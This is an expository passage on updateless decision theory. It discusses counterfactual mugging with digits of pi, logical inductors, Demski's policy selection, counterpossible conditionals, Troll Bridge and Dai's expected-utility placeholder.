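The agent could keep the weights at 1/2 and take the outcomes from the description of the problem, whatever it later calculates. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent willing to bet on digits of pi must do this. Suppose an AI can't work out the millionth digit, but can write a program that will play the game for it with as much computing power as it needs. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts the bet, so it writes a program that pays, even though whether the digit is odd or even may be as obvious to that program as 2 + 2 = 4.

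*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two agents. The "stupid" agent can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, while the "smart" agent can compute it. The argument about the program implies that a stupid agent about to become smart should want to keep paying afterward.

The argument leaves open which facts to treat this way. Dai asked Nesov whether an agent should still pay if the predictor replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "0". If not, what is special about the digit, given that the agent can compute both?

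Nesov suggested treating the digit's position in pi as the random element. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so a random choice between those positions works like a coin toss. If somebody chose the position at random, there is no puzzle, because the choice could have fallen on an odd digit. Otherwise the agent has to decide which collection of facts the digit's parity belongs to. About half the known digits of pi are even, but so are half the digits from 0 to 9, so the fact that 0 is even could also be treated as the result of a fair coin toss.

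How the predictor chose the digit also matters. One reader worried that if the predictor already knew the digits, it could keep choosing even ones and collect $100 each time. Nesov's predictor doesn't do this, but an agent should refuse to pay if this suspicion leads it to give the odd case less than a 1 in 101 chance.

Treating every unproved claim as an independent coin toss leads to sure losses. Suppose the agent hasn't noticed that "the digit is even" and "the digit plus one is odd" are equivalent. It gives a probability of 1/4 to the first being true and the second false, so it would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in that impossible case. A useful prior over mathematics has to include connections between claims without including all the answers.

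### Prices for unproved claims

A logical inductor is an attempt to meet that requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 1/2. A slow deductive process outputs new theorems day by day. The traders are strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out, and they trade on patterns in the prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

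For example, suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader that sold a share each time would keep 30 cents in nine cases out of ten and lose 70 cents in the other, for an average gain of 20 cents. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. If distant digits are as hard to predict as they seem, the price settles near 10 cents. By the same reasoning, the price of "this digit is odd" settles near 50 cents. It stays there until somebody can compute the digit, then moves towards $1 or $0.

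Traders also push the prices of related claims toward consistency. Once a trader detects that two claims can't both be true, it can profit if their prices add up to more than $1, even if neither claim has been settled. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts logical inductors with programs like FairBot, which either find a proof within their search limit or don't. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to claims that haven't yet been proved or disproved.

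Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists but describe it as impractical. Its good behaviour may take a very long time to appear, and it isn't a method for making decisions.

### Choosing the stage

In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to select a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and gives the later prices to the policy as an observation, and the policy returns an action.

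In the pi version of the mugging, the early price of "odd" is about 50 cents, so paying is the better policy, as it is with a coin. By the time the predictor asks for the money, the later prices show that the digit is even, but the policy is still to pay.

This works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right stage:

| When the agent chooses its policy | Early price of "odd" | What it does |
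|---|---|---|
| Before the market understands the problem | Could be anything | Unpredictable |
| After it understands the problem, but before it can compute the digit | About 50 cents | Pays |
| After it computes the digit | Close to nothing | Refuses |

If the market has run for too short a time, its prices may not yet reflect that the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's policy, so it may assign an absurd value to paying. A market that has run for too long has in effect already updated. Refusing becomes the better policy once the price of "odd" falls below about a cent, the same 1 in 101 threshold as before.

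The middle row also suggests an answer to Dai's question about 0. There may be no stage at which the market can process a story about predictors and payments but hasn't yet settled that 0 is even. Demski accepts that choosing at an earlier stage, which makes the agent pay on easier calculations, also means "you have to accept crazier possibilities".

Other problems require the agent to choose its policy at a different stage of its reasoning. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the forecast before it acts. An agent that chooses its policy after working out the forecast treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to expect this. To do well, the agent has to choose its policy early enough that the predictor can follow its reasoning.

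In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. It sees a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists.

One commenter on the post warns that an AI that goes back too far may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that doesn't go back far enough may miss chances to cooperate. Another reader suggests using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. That would help if the earlier stage were obviously right, but someone still has to choose it. Demski calls the whole method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the stage.

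More computing power might not solve this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. A realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions in advance.

### Reasoning from an impossible premise

Perhaps the agent can say directly what would happen if the digit were odd. Philosophers call conditionals like this counterpossibles, because their premise couldn't be true. David Lewis evaluates conditionals by looking at the nearest possible worlds where the premise holds. There are no possible worlds where the 10,000th digit is odd, so on the standard version of this account, every conditional with that premise is true by default. That makes it true both that the predictor would pay if the digit were odd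 and that it wouldn't.

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) avoids this by adding worlds where logic can fail. It has three tiers: metaphysically possible worlds, worlds that are logically but not metaphysically possible, and "anti-logical" worlds, which need not obey classical logic. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to each premise. The anti-logical tier can contain a world where the digit is odd but not everything is true, so one of the two conditionals about the predictor can be true and the other false. But the selection function is part of the model, so somebody still has to decide which impossible worlds are relevant, and that decision determines whether the agent should pay.

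Nesov's predictor decides whether to award the prize by editing the agent's program. For example, suppose the agent's program calculates the 10,001st digit, which is odd, and pays if the digit is odd. A predictor that forecasts the agent's actual behavior finds that it pays, but Nesov's predictor needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. It therefore replaces the result of the agent's test with "false" and runs the edited program, which refuses to pay, so the agent gets no prize. The editing creates no contradiction because the edited program is consistent, though it differs from the original.

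In general, it's less clear where to make the edit. One reader asked Nesov what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The obvious answer is 38, with 8 in the units column and 3 in the tens, but someone who multiplies in binary may never work out 3 × 3 as a separate step. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", because the question makes sense only about a particular step in a particular system. Nesov expected a digit of pi to be fairly easy to isolate, and the evenness of 1 to be much harder because so much else depends on it.

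Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a mathematical truth were different. The predictor's answer depends on how its programmer wrote it. An agent that knew the details, and wanted the prize enough, would rewrite itself so that the edited version gave the profitable answer. In Dai's view, if such problems count, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent, because an agent using any procedure would sometimes want to replace it.

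Dai made an exception for a predictor that asks only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, because anyone can run the agent's program on that input.

### What depends on the agent's answer

In the founding post, Dai takes a similar approach to actions, considering what follows if the agent's program, S, gives one output instead of another, rather than how mathematics would change if a digit were different. In a later comment under *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, Dai says that an agent that knows its own source code could define the consequences of doing X as the logical consequences of the statement "S outputs X". The forecast depends on S, but the digit of pi doesn't, so the digit stays the same.

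The agent learns from this how the predictor will respond to its policy. But the prize also requires an odd digit, so the agent still needs a weight for the odd case from another source.

Like functional decision theory, the approach has an impossible premise of its own. If S pays, then "S refuses" is as false as "the 10,000th digit is odd". Soares and Fallenstein discuss drawing a diagram in which everything that depends on the agent's algorithm descends from a single node. The agent would change that node and see what else changed, but they say that nobody knows how to draw the logical links in general. Dai adds the more ordinary difficulty that people don't know their own source code.

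A natural alternative is to use conditional probabilities and evaluate each action by how well things go in the cases where the agent takes it. Demski and Garrabrant test this on an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, the probability of its taking the $10 is zero, so calculating what would follow from taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero.

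Agents that rely on proofs can do even worse. Suppose an agent looks for a proof that one bill is better, and takes the $10 if it finds nothing. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent wouldn't take the $10 and a false premise implies anything. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, which is also why the two FairBots cooperate, the statement has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

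Some uncertainty about its own actions keeps an agent from dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the answers sensible. Both papers describe an agent that takes the better action only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. For example, suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent. The agent goes right once in a million choices, always because of damage, and a damaged agent averages −100. Conditional on going right, it expects −100, so it keeps going left. That estimate is accurate for damaged agents, but it doesn't measure what a healthy agent would gain by going right.

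A market in conditional bets has the same weakness. Suppose a trader bets that taking the $10 bill leads to disaster, and the bet is cancelled if the agent takes the $5. As long as the agent keeps taking the $5, the trader never loses money, and the price can stay wrong.

One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at times it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can also mislead it. Someone applying to be a security guard might find that stealing goes well as a rare experiment, because even an interviewer who is a good judge of character doesn't expect it. But a candidate with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't be hired. An updateless agent needs to know about settled policies, and evidence from random lapses can be misleading about them.

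The Troll Bridge problem makes this worse. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment, but not if it crosses for any other reason. The agent would do best to cross normally. But even if it starts out believing crossing normally is safe, it eventually finds an argument based on Löb's theorem that crossing is bad, and then stays away except when it experiments. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this.

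In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski is reluctant to give up conditional probabilities. If an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action, it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski therefore thinks the two expectations should be equal, but still finds Troll Bridge worrying. As one way out, Demski suggests requiring them to be equal while still treating them as separate things. The difficulty in the mugging is that an agent almost certain to pay has to judge refusal by the rare cases where something made it refuse.

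### If every mathematical structure exists

A model in which the worlds coexist might seem to help, since it lets the agent consider worlds other than its own. The third example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is the most extreme case, the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai's agent would have preferences about all of mathematics and would try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions.

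For a coin, this gives the agent a reason to pay, because in some universe the coin lands heads and the predictor hands over $10,000. But there is no structure where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. Logicians study unusual versions of arithmetic that disagree about some unprovable statements, but they all agree about any calculation that finishes, including this one. Curved space may change the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but it doesn't change the number pi, which is what the predictor is asking about.

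The multiverse does contain the predictor's calculation of what an agent would do if told something false. For the 10,001st digit, which is odd, the predictor works out how the agent would respond to hearing that it is even. That calculation exists, and real money depends on its result. To see whether this is enough, suppose the predictor plays the game with many digits of pi, half of them odd. The average gain per digit then depends on whether the predictor only tells the agent that the digit is even or also edits the agent's own calculation to agree:

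| Policy on being told "even" | Predictor only tells the agent | Predictor also edits the agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, and pay only if it turns out to be odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor only tells the agent that the digit is even, the agent should check the digit. If it is even, the request is real, so the agent keeps its $100. If it is odd, the agent can infer that it is inside the predictor's calculation, so it agrees to pay, which costs nothing and wins the real agent $10,000.

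If the predictor also edits the calculation, checking doesn't help, because the agent gets "even" either way. Dai suggested that the agent should treat itself as uncertain about its own source code, since the digit may be even or the predictor may have altered the program. The agent should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. It can do this while still believing that a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise.

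So the predictor's calculation can give an agent a reason to pay without any impossible worlds. But the money comes from digits that really are odd, and these are in the same mathematics as the even ones. An agent that knows it is facing a real request about the 10,000th digit gains nothing this way. Its answer determines the result of the predictor's calculation, but no structure contains a payment that depends on the 10,000th digit being odd, so paying costs $100 wherever this request occurs. If the agent should still pay, the reason has to be that it once gave some weight to the digit being odd, not that a world where the digit is odd exists.

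Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where this difference accumulates. The predictor returns a week after the first mugging and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the calculation hasn't changed. An agent that always paid would gain an average of $4,950 a week if the predictor used a new digit of pi each week, but would lose $5,200 a year if the predictor reused the 10,000th digit every week.

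Demski defends an "open-minded" version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent can revise its prior when it thinks of something its earlier self missed. This seems sensible for new ideas, but the agent needs a way to tell them from ordinary calculations. If it revised its prior after every calculation, it would simply be updating.

### Dai's placeholder

In Dai's general form of utility, U(E1, E2, E3, …), the heads world and the tails world are both entries in the list, so they can both count toward utility. The digit is a fact about how a world unfolds rather than an entry, so an agent that doesn't know it is uncertain which list is correct. Dai's agent averages utility over the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities. So even when the worlds coexist, the mathematical possibilities are mutually exclusive, and all but one of them are contradictory.

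This can change what an agent does. The agent that cares only about its balance in whichever world leaves it poorer starts with $100. It refuses to pay when the predictor uses a coin, because paying leaves it with nothing in the tails world. When the predictor uses a digit of pi, there is only one world, and paying leaves the agent with either $0 or $10,100. Before it calculates the digit, the agent values paying at $5,050 and refusing at $100, so it chooses a policy of paying.

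That result relies on averaging over mathematical possibilities, which Dai never claimed to have justified. The founding post used expected utility as a placeholder here, and Dai still knew of no replacement in a March 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*.

Some later work has made progress on related problems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Their agents maximize expected utility, so the results build on the placeholder rather than replace it. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to unproved statements. An agent with those probabilities still needs a reason to average over cases it may later find contradictory. In a comment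 on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalls that the theory looked like a clearer advance early on, partly because nobody knew how long its open problems would stay open.
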